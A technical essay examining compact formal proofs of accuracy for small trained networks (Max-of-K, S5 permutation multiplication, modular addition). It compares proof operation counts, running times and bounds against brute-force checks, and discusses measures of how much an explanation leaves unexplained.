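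The fully quadratic proof uses the approximations that need the fewest operations for both the attention scores and the direct path, reducing the work on each from *v*²*d* to *vd*. It loses another 42 points and, after rounding, the total operation count is unchanged. At the sizes in this experiment, multiplying out the two tables that the proof avoids takes about 0.8 million operations, so even a replacement that needed no operations would remove little more than a third of the 2.1 million, leaving the copying path and the loop over pairs of tokens.

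Some variants that rely on SVD alone to limit the error take 2²² operations, more than the plain sub-cubic proof, even though their formulas predict fewer. With a vocabulary of 64, checking the decomposition can take more operations than the multiplication it replaces. The formulas would be a better guide at a much larger vocabulary, but nobody has run these proofs at that size.

### Longer inputs

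Gross and colleagues also tested whether the proofs carry over to other input lengths, using networks trained to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. With a vocabulary of 64, the results for brute force and the cubic proof are:

| Numbers in the input | Brute force, FLOPs | Cubic proof, FLOPs | Average cubic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| 5 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% |
| 10 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% |
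| 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |

The cubic proof's operation count rises 16-fold when the input grows from four numbers to twenty, which is consistent with the predicted 25-fold rise after allowing for rounding. Even for the longer inputs, computing a cubic bound took less than two minutes.

Gross and colleagues did not run the brute-force checks counted in the last three rows. Brute force on Max-of-20 would take far longer than Gross estimated when he told Filan it would take roughly as long as training GPT-4. If Max-of-4 takes a minute and a half, the same machine would need about two hours for Max-of-5, half a million years for Max-of-10 and about 10²⁴ years for Max-of-20.

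Without a brute-force run, the networks' exact accuracy on longer inputs is unknown. Gross and colleagues estimated it by importance sampling, which draws some kinds of input more often than their natural share and then weights the results to correct for this. The estimate affects only the tightness, which is the bound divided by the true accuracy, and not the 88.4% guarantee.

### Two figures for the same check

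Gross and colleagues first put the brute-force count for Max-of-4 at 2⁴⁰ FLOPs in June 2024, but later versions of the paper give 2⁴⁷, 128 times as many. The count for the cubic proof stayed at 2²⁵, so its compression ratio rose from about 33,000 to about 4.2 million.

The network is small enough to check the figure by hand. Multiplying an *m*-by-*k* table by a *k*-by-*n* table takes about 2*mkn* operations, the convention that *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano* also uses. For one sequence of four tokens, that gives:

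| Step | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Embed four tokens by multiplying with the whole table | 16,384 |
| Apply the attention head's four weight tables at four positions | 32,768 |
| Compare the positions and average what they hold | 2,048 |
| Compute 64 output scores at all four positions | 16,384 |
| Total | 67,584 |

Softmax and a few additions add a few hundred more operations. The total per sequence is close to 2¹⁶, and there are 2²⁴ sequences, so the whole check takes about 2⁴⁰ operations. A count of 2⁴⁷ would mean 2²³, or 8.4 million, operations per sequence. The network has 8,320 weights, so it would have to use each one about 500 times to process four tokens.

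The other proofs' counts also fit 2⁴⁰ better. The ratio of FLOP count to formula value is 8 for the cubic proof and about 11 for the sub-cubic proof. For brute force, the ratio is also 8 if the count is 2⁴⁰, but 1,024 if it is 2⁴⁷. The running time fits 2⁴⁰ better too. Finishing in 60 to 90 seconds would require 12 to 18 billion operations a second for 2⁴⁰, an ordinary speed for a processor, and about 2 trillion a second for 2⁴⁷. Gross and colleagues note that their networks were small enough not to need graphics processors.

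The counts for longer inputs help locate the extra operations. Dividing each brute-force figure by the number of sequences gives 2²³ operations per sequence for four numbers, 2²⁴ for five, 2²⁶ for ten and 2²⁸ for twenty, so the count grows roughly with the square of the input length. In the actual network, only the comparison of positions grows that way, and it is the smallest item in the hand count. The later figures include a quadratic term several thousand times too large for that step.

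The cause of the change is still unclear. Both versions of the paper describe the counting method in the same words. *Compact Proofs* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), a set of slides for an October talk, shows the brute-force program. For each sequence, the program runs the network once, keeps the scores at the last position and compares the answer with the true maximum. Nothing in that loop would take 8.4 million operations. The evidence therefore favours 2⁴⁰, which gives the cubic proof a compression ratio of about 33,000 and matches the prediction from the formulas.

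The cubic proof's average bound also fell, from 98.4% in June 2024 to 95.3% later, and the sub-cubic proof's fell from 83% to 82% and then to 70%. The paper gives no reason, but there is a possible one in the cubic verifier printed on the slides. One line of the program sets the attention on the smaller tokens equal to the attention on the last token, or to zero when the last token is the largest. In the second case the verifier leaves out the harm that smaller tokens can do, so its bound may be too high. The line also contradicts the description of the function printed above it. Correcting the line would lower the bound, although the slides may not show the code that produced either set of results.

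The same program counts the 2,080 sequences that contain only the largest token and the last token as correct, without checking the test result. This can raise the bound by at most 0.012 percentage points. Both mistakes are in *C*, the part of the proof that runs on a computer. A pen-and-paper argument about the intended algorithm would not catch them, but writing *C* and *Q* together in a proof assistant would.

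### A more efficient brute-force check

Even 2⁴⁰ is more work than an exhaustive check needs, because brute force can also use the cubic proof's five stored tables.

Building the tables takes about 1.4 million operations. The program then needs about 590 operations for each sequence:

- 15 to add up the attention scores and apply softmax;
- 448 to take the weighted sum of four rows of 64 output scores;
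- 64 to add the direct path;
- 63 to find the highest score.

The total for all sequences is about 2³³, less than a hundredth of the hand count for ordinary runs.

Sharing sums between sequences reduces the work further. Softmax divides the attention weights by their total. If the program skips this division and multiplies the direct path by the same total, all 64 output scores grow by the same factor, and the highest stays the highest. The scores can then be written as

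*w*₁·(copy(*t*₁) + direct(*t*₄)) + … + *w*₄·(copy(*t*₄) + direct(*t*₄))

where *w*₁ to *w*₄ are the weights before division, and "copy" now includes the small contribution of the position. For a given last token, each of the four terms depends on a single token and its position, so the program can compute all the possible terms in advance. It then works through the sequences in order, changing one token at a time and keeping the sum of the other three terms. Each new sequence takes 64 additions and 63 comparisons. The whole check takes about 2.1 billion operations, or 2³¹, and the preparation adds less than 1%.

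In exact arithmetic this program gets the same accuracy as ordinary brute force, and it still uses nothing about what the network learned. It leaves the cubic and sub-cubic proofs much less to save:

| Version of brute force | FLOPs | Cubic proof's compression ratio (bound 95.3%) | Best sub-cubic proof's compression ratio (bound 70.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest published figure | 2⁴⁷ | 2²² | 2²⁶ |
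| Hand count of ordinary runs | 2⁴⁰ | 2¹⁵ | 2¹⁹ |
| With stored tables | 2³³ | 2⁸ | 2¹² |
| With stored tables and shared sums | 2³¹ | 2⁶ | 2¹⁰ |

The cubic proof takes about 1/64 as many operations as the most efficient of these checks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the cubic proof, because its count comes from code that nobody had tuned in this way. Its 2²⁵ operations, spread over the 178,816 cases in its loops, come to nearly 190 per case, and a careful programmer could probably lower that.

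A partial check is an even stricter baseline. Running 70.2% of the sequences takes about 1.5 billion operations with stored tables and shared sums, about 700 times as many as the best sub-cubic proof. A partial check that guarantees 28.3% would take about 300 times as many operations as the fully quadratic proof.

Counting cases gives ratios similar to those for the efficient baseline. In a February 2024 talk, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross listed 16,777,216 sequences for brute force, 1,048,576 for the cubic proof and about 65,536 for the sub-cubic proof. By that measure the cubic proof is 16 times shorter than brute force, or 94 times shorter using the 178,816 cases in the published loops. The FLOP ratios are much larger mainly because the standard brute-force program performs tens of thousands of operations per case and the cubic verifier performs a few hundred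 at most, a difference that comes mostly from storing tables.

The choice of baseline matters much less for longer inputs, because no optimization that still handles the sequences one at a time can make up for how many there are. Stored tables and shared sums would reduce brute force to about 2³⁷ operations for five numbers, 2⁶⁷ for ten and 2¹²⁷ for twenty. The cubic proof would still be 2,000 times shorter for five numbers and 2³⁹ times shorter for ten.

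### The work of finding the proof

None of these counts includes the work of finding the proof.

Humans do most of the work of designing the proof. Gross told Filan that he starts by choosing a target length, such as a cubic or quadratic number of steps in the vocabulary size, which limits how many cases the verifier can distinguish. He then goes through the network part by part and looks for the division into cases that captures as much of the variation as the target allows. A cubic target allows a loop over three things, such as the last token, the largest token and either the largest of the other tokens or each possible answer. A proof can use different loops for different parts of the network.

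Searching for a proof also takes some computation. Gross and colleagues describe the search for the sub-cubic verifier's gaps as slow. For some comparisons, they also pick whichever of the 100 sub-cubic variants gives the highest bound for each network. Running all 100 would take around 2²⁸ operations, about six times as many as the cubic proof, which has a much better bound. The published count is 2²¹ because the finished proof contains the trace of only one variant.

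Whether this omission matters depends on the purpose of the measurement. Gross wants to grade explanations, including ones that an automated system might produce in future. For that purpose, it is right to count only the operations needed to check a proof, because a good explanation is no worse for having taken a long time to find. The rule also makes it hard to cheat, since extra search can produce a shorter proof or a tighter bound but never a false one.

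For someone who only wants to know how accurate a network is, searching for compact proofs on Max-of-4 takes more time than it could ever save. Brute force takes a minute and a half per network, or less than four hours for all 151, and a team of eight spent far longer than that on the proofs. For ten or twenty numbers, brute force is impossible, and the search is worth the effort if one needs a guarantee. Gross and colleagues worked out their interpretation on one network and then applied the same strategies to the other 150, so the human effort did not grow with the number of networks. But the gaps depend on the weights, so a program has to find them again for each network.

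### Why more understanding goes with lower bounds

The proofs that use the most knowledge of the network have the lowest bounds. Brute force uses none and gives a bound of 99.92%, while the fully quadratic proof uses nearly everything Gross and colleagues learned about the network and gives 28.3%. This looks odd if better explanations should give better proofs, and Gross and colleagues presented it as a puzzle.

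Within a single strategy, the relationship is reversed. Many sub-cubic proofs treat the table of attention scores as rank one, an approximation that is more accurate for some networks than for others. Gross and colleagues measured its accuracy by dividing the size of the table's largest component by the size of the second largest. Among the Max-of-4 networks, this ratio ranges from about 330 to over 1,000. Networks with a higher ratio tend to get a tighter bound from the same strategy at the same proof length.

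The pattern also holds for longer inputs. For the strategy that uses SVD to limit the error, Gross and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results at each input size. An increase of 100 in the ratio goes with a bound about 1.5 points higher relative to the true accuracy on networks for five numbers, and about 1 point higher on networks for twenty. The ratio accounts for only 22% to 42% of the variation among networks, depending on the input length and vocabulary.

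Gross and colleagues call this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears within each of several groups reverses when you pool the groups. Here the groups are classes of proof, which differ in length. A short proof has to use a lot of understanding, because checking each case separately would make it too long, and it also has to discard a lot of detail. The lost detail lowers the bound by more than the understanding raises it, so in the pooled data more understanding goes with lower bounds.

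"Understanding" refers to two different measurements in this argument. Within a class, Gross and colleagues measure how closely the network fits an assumption. Across classes, they measure how much a proof assumes by counting the free parameters it leaves unexplained. A proof can assume a lot that is only roughly true. Simpson's paradox strictly requires the same variable in both comparisons, so the label fits only loosely here, but the explanation in terms of length doesn't depend on the label.

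Comparing proofs of equal length resolves the puzzle. With 2²⁵ operations, the most efficient brute-force check covers about 1.5% of the sequences, while the cubic proof guarantees 95.3%. With 2²¹ operations, the same check covers less than 0.1%, while the best sub-cubic proof guarantees 70.2%. At both lengths, using knowledge of the network gives a much higher bound.

One variant of the sub-cubic proof uses the correct observation that the network's direct path has little effect, but it does hardly better than a check that uses no observations about the network. It approximates the direct path and limits the error by SVD alone, which is too crude a method. Its average bound is 0.00034%, or 57 of the 16.8 million sequences, and it takes about 2²¹ operations. Running the network on 57 sequences would take about 2²² operations.

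Gross and colleagues interpret the low bounds from short proofs in two ways. First, some loss may be unavoidable. Unless a network's behaviour has an exact short description, any short description omits something, and a verifier has to assume the worst about what is missing. Second, the bounds may be low because of gaps in what researchers know, in which case they will rise as interpretability improves.

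A low bound alone cannot show which of these is responsible, but parts of the proof offer some evidence. The leftover error in the attention scores behaves much like random noise, which suggests that it has no short explanation. But the mean+diff trick doubled the sub-cubic bound without changing the rounded operation count, so at least half of the final bound depended on better use of facts that Gross and colleagues already had.

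## Group multiplication and modular addition: running time and linear-time bounds

The Max-of-K networks have no MLP layers, which makes proofs about them easier to shorten. An MLP layer multiplies its input by one table of weights, applies a nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies by a second table. The function is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without ReLU, a verifier could multiply the two tables together once and store only the product, but with ReLU between them it has to keep both. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* that a chain of *k* tables of size *m* by *m* reduces to a single table with *m*² entries if every step is linear, but all *km*² entries remain if ReLU separates the steps.

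Wu et al. and Yip et al. both wrote proofs about networks with one such layer. Wu et al. timed their verifier against brute force, while Yip et al. used only a formula to calculate how much computation they saved.

### Multiplying permutations

A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them, and there are 120 in total. Doing one and then another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call this operation multiplication and the set of permutations the group S5. The network receives two permutations, *x* and *y*, and has to output their product, so there are 14,400 possible inputs and 120 possible answers.

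Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on this task from different random starting points. Each has a single layer of *m* = 128 neurons. After some simplification, the score it gives to an answer *z* is

score(*z*) = *b*(*z*) + Σ *uᵢ*(*z*) · ReLU(*lᵢ*(*x*) + *rᵢ*(*y*))

where the sum runs over the neurons. Neuron *i* has one number for each possible *x*, one for each possible *y* and one for each possible answer, and *b*(*z*) is a constant added to each answer's score.

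Computing all the scores for one pair takes about *m*|*G*| steps, where |*G*| = 120 is the size of the group. Brute force repeats this for all |*G*|² pairs, so it takes O(*m*|*G*|³) steps, or about 221 million. The number of inputs is only the square of the group size, which limits how much a shorter proof can save. A useful verifier has to read nearly all of the network's 46,200 weights, so it can be at most about 4,800 times shorter than brute force.

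### One run in place of 14,400

According to Wu and colleagues, the networks represent each shuffle as a movement of a symmetrical shape. For example, the shuffles of four objects match the rotations and reflections of a tetrahedron, which rearrange its four corners. For five objects, the simplest such shape has five evenly spaced corners in four-dimensional space. Wu and colleagues extracted a tetrahedron from the weights of a network trained on the shuffles of four objects (S4), and an icosahedron from the weights of one trained on A5, a group containing half of the 120 shuffles of five objects (S5).

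Each neuron corresponds to an ordered pair of corners, so a full set for the five-cornered shape has at least 25 neurons. Together they lower the scores of wrong answers. The neurons that would lower the right answer's score most are those whose two corners coincide after *x* and *y* move them, and for these neurons the input to ReLU is zero.

If a network follows this scheme exactly, the right answer leads the 119 wrong answers by the same 119 amounts for every input pair, though in a different order. The smallest lead, called the margin, is therefore the same for all 14,400 pairs, so one run of the network is enough to find it.

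Real networks follow the scheme only approximately, so the verifier has to allow for the difference. It works in four steps:

1. It reads an interpretation that assigns each neuron to a shape and a pair of corners, checks that the group really does permute those corners, and builds an idealised network that follows the scheme exactly.
2. It runs the idealised network once and records the margin *M*.
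3. For each pair, it computes a ceiling *L*(*x*, *y*) on how much of that margin the real network could lose.
4. It counts the pairs for which *M* is greater than *L*(*x*, *y*) and divides by 14,400.

Step 3 would be as slow as brute force if the verifier compared the two networks' scores one answer at a time. Instead, it uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results never gives more than the product of the lists' lengths (the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Write *h* for the 128 neuron outputs on a given pair and *u*(*z*) for the 128 weights leading to answer *z*, and mark the idealised versions with a prime. Then the two networks' scores for any answer differ by at most

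max‖*u* − *u′*‖ · ‖*h*‖ + max‖*u′*‖ · ‖*h* − *h′*‖ + max|*b* − *b′*|

where each maximum is over the 120 answers. The verifier finds the three maxima once. For each pair it then needs only the lengths of two lists of 128 numbers, plus the exact difference in the right answer's score. No loop over answers remains, so the total falls to O(*m*|*G*|²).

The upper bound is loose because the inequality allows for the worst case, in which the errors in the weights align perfectly with the neurons' outputs. Wu and colleagues also give a looser bound that takes only O(*m*|*G*|) steps to compute, about as many as there are weights.

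### A predicted factor of 120 and a measured factor of 3

The two cost formulas predict that the verifier will be |*G*| = 120 times faster than brute force. On a laptop processor, Wu and colleagues measured an average of 2.20 seconds for brute force and 0.75 seconds for the verifier, making the verifier 2.9 times faster.

Constant factors explain part of the shortfall. In the brute-force program, each step of the formula takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The verifier takes about 13 operations for each neuron and each pair, because it has to compute the output of both the real and the idealised neuron, subtract, square, add to two running totals, and update two scores for the right answer. By a hand count, the verifier needs around 25 million operations, including the preparation, and brute force needs around 450 million, about 18 times as many.

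The rest of the shortfall arises because the verifier ran fewer operations per second than brute force. Dividing the hand counts by the measured times gives about 200 million operations a second for brute force and about 33 million for the verifier. Both rates are very slow compared with brute force on Max-of-4, where the hand count implied at least 12 billion a second. At that speed, either program would finish in under a twentieth of a second. Both programs therefore probably spent most of their time on overhead, such as moving data and starting each library call, rather than on arithmetic. This overhead is relatively larger for the verifier because its work consists of many small steps.

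Running time includes delays that matter to a verifier's user but that an operation count leaves out, such as those caused by memory traffic. But it also depends on the machine and on how well each program is written, and neither has much to do with how well an explanation compresses a network. Wu and colleagues used elapsed time as a stand-in for FLOPs, and it is a poor one for programs this small. A programmer could probably change the ratio a lot in either direction by improving only one of the programs.

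Timing a single group also can't separate fixed overhead from running time that grows with the size of the group. Wu and colleagues timed their verifier on S4 and A5 as well, but those networks have 64 and 256 neurons, so group size and the number of neurons change together.

The measured speedup is even smaller when the verifier is compared with a partial check of the inputs. The verifier's average bound over all 100 networks is 50.4%, which brute force can guarantee by running about half of the pairs. That would take about 1.1 seconds, so the verifier is only about 1.5 times as fast. For a network with a bound near 100%, brute force would have to run nearly all the pairs, and the speedup stays close to 3.

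The 0.75 seconds exclude the time to build the interpretation. A program builds it by fitting each neuron's weights to the group's possible shapes and clustering the results to find the corners. The clustering is fragile, so Wu and colleagues ran it several times for each network and kept the interpretation that gave the highest bound. As with the gaps on Max-of-4, this search does not count towards the proof's length.

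### Which networks got a good bound

The verifier's bounds averaged 50.4% across the 100 networks, but they were near 100% for roughly half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Forty-five networks got a bound of at least 95%.

Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many did not follow the scheme. In some networks, a direction in space that should be the same for all neurons of a shape varied between neurons. These networks also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poor solution. In others, some pairs of corners had no neuron. The 55 networks without either problem have an average bound of 91.7%. Since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%, the other 45 contributed almost nothing to the overall average.

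The 91.7% needs some care because the criteria for excluding a network came from studying the ones with bad bounds. The verifier also checks directly for a constant direction and relies on a complete set of corner pairs, so a network that lacks either is almost certain to get 0%. Still, the failed proofs led Wu and colleagues to these differences, even though all 100 networks had passed the tests that earlier researchers used for their own explanations.

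The same verifier does worse on other groups. Its explanation did not fit 48% of the networks trained on S4 or 78% of those trained on A5, although the verifier gave some useful bounds for the rest. Wu and colleagues also tried to bound the loss but could not get a meaningful result.

### An explanation with a bound of 0%

Two earlier papers had explained the same kind of network in different ways. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network turns each permutation into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, argued that each neuron rules out a set of answers that form a coset, one of the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. For example, a neuron might respond whenever the product does not move the second card to the fourth place, and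 lower the scores of all the shuffles that do. Enough of these neurons together rule out every wrong answer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, open with this disagreement as an example of why interpretability needs agreed standards for choosing between explanations. They draw up a list of qualities that make an explanation good, taken from the philosophy of science, and conclude that compact proofs are a promising method because they take many of these qualities into account. (Jaburi is also an author of the group-multiplication study.)

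Wu and colleagues also wrote a verifier for the coset explanation, with the same O(*m*|*G*|²) cost as the verifier for their own explanation. It gave a bound of 0% for every network. The coset explanation specifies when a neuron's input is near zero, but not how large the input is otherwise or exactly how the neuron's output affects each answer, so the verifier has to assume the worst case for both. Its idealised networks gave the right answer a positive margin, but the upper bound on their difference from the real network was much larger than that margin. The explanation also omits the constants *b*(*z*), which are large in practice. Wu and colleagues trained further networks without these constants to test the explanation more fairly, and the bounds were still 0%.

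This does not show that the coset explanation is false. The neurons in all 100 networks have the coset property, as well as the matrix property that Chughtai and colleagues described. Wu and colleagues prove that a set of weights with both properties must come from a shape whose corners the group permutes. The two earlier papers each found part of this structure, but neither explained how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues caution that a poor or vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, although a tight bound is strong evidence for one. Turning an informal explanation into a verifier involves many choices, and some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary.

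Experiments that alter a network have the opposite weakness, because other explanations would also predict the results that the coset explanation correctly predicted. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset explanation by measuring how accuracy changed after alterations such as swapping the two inputs' weight tables or replacing ReLU with the absolute value. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on networks trained to add modulo 53, where the coset explanation cannot apply because 53 is prime and the group's only smaller subgroup is the trivial one. The results went in the same direction as before. For instance, swapping the tables reduced accuracy from 99.55% to 3.85%, compared with a fall from 99.99% to 1% on S5.

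### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Wu and colleagues suspect that the networks with missing corner pairs approximate a sum over all pairs by an integral. Yip and colleagues had found a network that does this on a related task, addition modulo 59, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Their network is a one-layer transformer with fixed attention weights, so its MLP layer of 512 neurons is the only nonlinear part. It answers all 59² = 3,481 input pairs correctly.

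In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) had worked out what this layer does by running it on every input. For *n* inputs, this takes O(*n* · *d*_mlp · *d*_model) steps, or about 228 million, where *d*_mlp = 512 is the number of neurons and *d*_model = 128 is the width of the network. Yip and colleagues aimed for O(*d*_mlp · *d*_model + *n*), or about 69,000, so that the number of steps would grow in proportion to the number of weights in the layer plus the number of inputs. Both figures leave out constant factors, including the factor of 2 for the layer's two weight tables. By these formulas, the second method would take about 3,300 times fewer steps, but Yip and colleagues give no running times to compare with this estimate.

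The network places each number on several circles, like the hours on a clock face. A step from one number to the next covers a different angle on each circle, and Yip and colleagues label the circles by frequency. On the circle with frequency 12, adding 1 moves a number 12/59 of the way round. Before the MLP layer, the network averages the points for the two inputs, *a* and *b*, which gives a point at the angle halfway between them, *s*. The MLP layer then has to double this angle, because *a* + *b* lies at angle 2*s*.

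ReLU has no obvious way to double an angle. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons do it by approximating an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(*s* + *φ*)) · cos(*t* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(2*s* − *t*)

The integral runs over a full circle, and *t* is the angle of a possible answer *c*. The right-hand side is largest when *t* = 2*s*, which is when *c* is the correct sum. A network can approximate the integral by adding up the areas of many thin rectangles under the curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The rectangle's height is the value of the curve at the neuron's own angle *φᵢ*, and the size of the neuron's weights sets the width.

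The weights fit this account well. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, nearly every neuron works mainly on one circle. The angle in each neuron's output weights is almost exactly twice the angle in its input weights, as the formula requires. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring neurons' angles average 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 rectangles. The angles are not very evenly spaced, since the standard deviation of the gaps is 0.049.

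### From a limit on the slope to a guaranteed error

If the layer approximates an integral, a verifier can bound its error without running it. Yip and colleagues first split ReLU into two parts, ReLU(*x*) = *x*/2 + |*x*|/2. The *x*/2 part is linear, so a verifier can store its effect in a table. The integral of this part is also zero, which makes a relative error meaningless. The bound therefore covers only the absolute-value part, where the curve is

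*g*(*φ*) = |cos(*s* + *φ*)| · cos(*t* + 2*φ*)

The slope of this curve is never steeper than 2, whatever the values of *s* and *t*. At a distance *δ* from a neuron's angle, the curve can therefore differ from the height of that neuron's rectangle by at most 2*δ*. Adding up this difference across the rectangle gives a ceiling on the neuron's error. If *φᵢ* lies between the rectangle's left edge *p* and right edge *q*, the ceiling is

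(*φᵢ* − *p*)² + (*q* − *φᵢ*)²

If *φᵢ* lies outside the rectangle, the ceiling is the larger of these two squares minus the smaller. The paper swaps the two cases, which would mean that a rectangle centred on its neuron's angle has no error. If the code contains the same mistake, the published bounds will need recalculating.

The verifier adds up the upper bounds for all the neurons, plus a term for neurons whose output angle is not exactly twice the input angle. Neither calculation depends on *a*, *b* or *c*, so a single pass over the neurons covers all 205,379 combinations of two inputs and a possible answer.

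Yip and colleagues divide the error by the average size of the true integral. A relative error of 1 is what one would get by ignoring the layer and predicting zero every time, so a guarantee below 1 is informative. The results for the network's four frequencies are:

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual relative error, by brute force | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Guaranteed relative error, in linear time | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

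The guaranteed errors are between 11 and 16 times the actual ones. Most of the excess comes from the uneven spacing of the neurons. For frequency 12, the guaranteed error before division is 0.59, and mismatched angles account for 0.14 of this. The rectangles account for the other 0.45, which would fall to about 0.09 if all 116 were equally wide and centred on their neurons' angles. The rectangles crowd together in some places and leave gaps in others, but in the real network the resulting errors largely cancel. Yip and colleagues know about the cancellation but have no quick way to calculate it.

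The guarantee also depends on splitting ReLU first. When Yip and colleagues applied the method to ReLU as a whole, the guaranteed relative errors ranged from about 0.8 to 1.3. For frequency 12, the result was worse than predicting zero.

To find out whether this network was typical, they trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, as the explanation requires. These 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total, 295 of which had actual errors that were all below 0.1. For those 295, the median guaranteed integration error was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for predicting zero, and the guarantee was better than predicting zero for 99% of them. These figures describe the networks that fit the explanation best, and finding which frequencies have low actual errors requires a brute-force run.

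### What the bound on one layer leaves out

Yip and colleagues bound the error in one part of one layer, so none of these percentages is an accuracy. Wu and colleagues do bound accuracy, the share of inputs that the whole network gets right. To get from an error bound to an accuracy bound, a verifier has to show that the error is smaller than the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score. Wu and colleagues do this by comparing *M* with *L*, but Yip and colleagues' modular-addition study does not include this step.

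A complete bound on the network's output scores, which Yip and colleagues list as future work, would have to account for everything the current bound omits, including the linear half of ReLU, the layer's constant terms and the route that skips the layer. Some of the omitted terms matter for accuracy. When *a* and *b* are nearly opposite each other on a circle, their average lies close to the centre and its direction carries little information. The network compensates with a weaker signal at twice the main frequency, which the current bound leaves out.

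They also describe their method as highly labour-intensive, since someone had to recognise the integral before anyone could write the proof. *Interactions between crosscoder features* tries to replace this step with an automatic one. For each neuron and each piece of text, its verifier would keep only the feature that contributes most and count the rest as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature makes up only about 30% of the total at a typical neuron, so the error is large. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the smaller features raised the share to 80%, but worsened its reconstruction of the network's activity by about 20%. The paper defines compactness as the verifier's running time, but its experiments measure the error and do not time a verifier against brute force.

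### Running times for networks without noise

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, do report times, for networks whose weights came from a language model instead of from training. The model read a description of a task in plain language and wrote a program that sets every weight. Bhattacharjee and colleagues then proved that 12 of 15 such networks give the right answer on every input in a stated range, one of them after they had corrected a single constant. They used whichever method suited each network:

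| Network's task | Inputs covered | Method | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 327,680 | Run every input | 4.5 s |
| Routing addresses | 2³² (4.3 billion) | Run 2²⁰ patterns that cover all addresses | 23 s |
| Card-number checksum | 10¹⁶ | Track 145 reachable states | 0.1 s |
| Checking a filled Sudoku grid | 9⁸¹ | Compare the weights with a template | under 1 s |
| Detecting check in chess | All boards of a stated type | Logic solver | 63 s |

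The method's running time depends on how many cases it has to distinguish and hardly at all on the number of inputs. At the speed of the arithmetic check, running all 10¹⁶ card numbers would take over 4,000 years. For the routing network, running every address at the measured speed would take about 26 hours instead of 23 seconds. These differences are too large for careful programming to reverse, unlike the factor of 3 on S5.

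The proofs also lose no accuracy. The language model mostly used small whole numbers and short binary fractions as weights, so these networks follow their intended algorithm exactly and a verifier does not have to allow for deviations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also showed that 32-bit arithmetic gives the same results as exact arithmetic for most of the networks, which the proofs about trained networks do not establish. In the networks trained on S5 and modular addition, the weights only approximate the algorithm, and most of the looseness in both verifiers' bounds comes from bounding the effect of the difference.

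Using a network's structure is not always faster than running it. The logic solver was the slowest method in the table. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026), a solver failed to finish within eight hours on inputs of length eight, so the researchers ran the program on every input instead.

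## Measuring explanations in bits and free parameters

Step counts and running times measure how much work a verifier does. To measure how much an explanation leaves unexplained, Gross and colleagues count free parameters, while the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that helped fund their work, counts bits.

### Free parameters on Max-of-4

Gross and colleagues wanted to quantify how much understanding a proof uses, so Lawrence Chan, one of the team, devised a measure called unexplained dimensionality. It is the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure are correct. A more detailed interpretation leaves fewer free parameters.

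Calculating a proof's unexplained dimensionality starts with dividing its treatment of the network into black boxes and white boxes. A black box is a part that the verifier only evaluates, such as a table it multiplies out. A white box is a part that the proof describes, for instance by stating that the table of attention scores is roughly rank one. White boxes add nothing to the total. Each black box adds the logarithm of the size of the set of functions that could stand in its place. A function that assigns two real numbers to each of 64 tokens adds 128, because specifying it takes 128 numbers.

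The brute-force proof has one black box, the whole network. It could be any function from the 64⁴ sequences to 64 output scores, so specifying it takes 64⁵ = 2³⁰ numbers, or about 1.07 billion. The cubic proof has five black boxes, which are its stored tables:

| Table | Size | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores by token | 64 × 64 | 4,096 |
| Attention scores by position | 64 × 4 | 256 |
| Copying by token | 64 × 64 | 4,096 |
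| Copying by position | 4 × 64 | 256 |
| Direct path | 64 × 64 | 4,096 |
| Total | | 12,800 |

The paper rounds this total to 2¹⁴. The sub-cubic proofs reduce it to 2¹² or 2¹³. For example, a rank-one table of attention scores needs only a column and a row of 64 numbers each, or 128 numbers instead of 4,096. The copying table alone has 2¹² entries, and every proof in the study multiplies it out, which is probably why no count is lower.

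These are counts of real numbers, not bits. Writing down a real number exactly can take infinitely many bits, so a count in bits would give any black box with real-valued outputs an infinite score. Allowing 32 bits per number would give about 34 billion bits for brute force and 410,000 for the cubic proof. But that would overstate how much a proof leaves unexplained, because small changes to most of these numbers would not change any of the network's answers.

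Gross and colleagues plotted unexplained dimensionality against FLOPs for all their proofs and found what they call a suggestive correlation, with longer proofs tending to leave more dimensions unexplained. Most of that pattern comes from the brute-force proof, which is far higher than the other proofs on both measures. The counts hardly vary among the sub-cubic proofs, and where they do, a longer proof can leave fewer dimensions unexplained. The plain sub-cubic proof leaves 2¹³ dimensions and takes 2²¹ FLOPs, while the version with low-rank attention scores leaves 2¹² and takes 2²². Proofs that approximate both the attention scores and the direct path leave more dimensions unexplained than proofs that approximate only the attention scores, although they use more of the interpretation.

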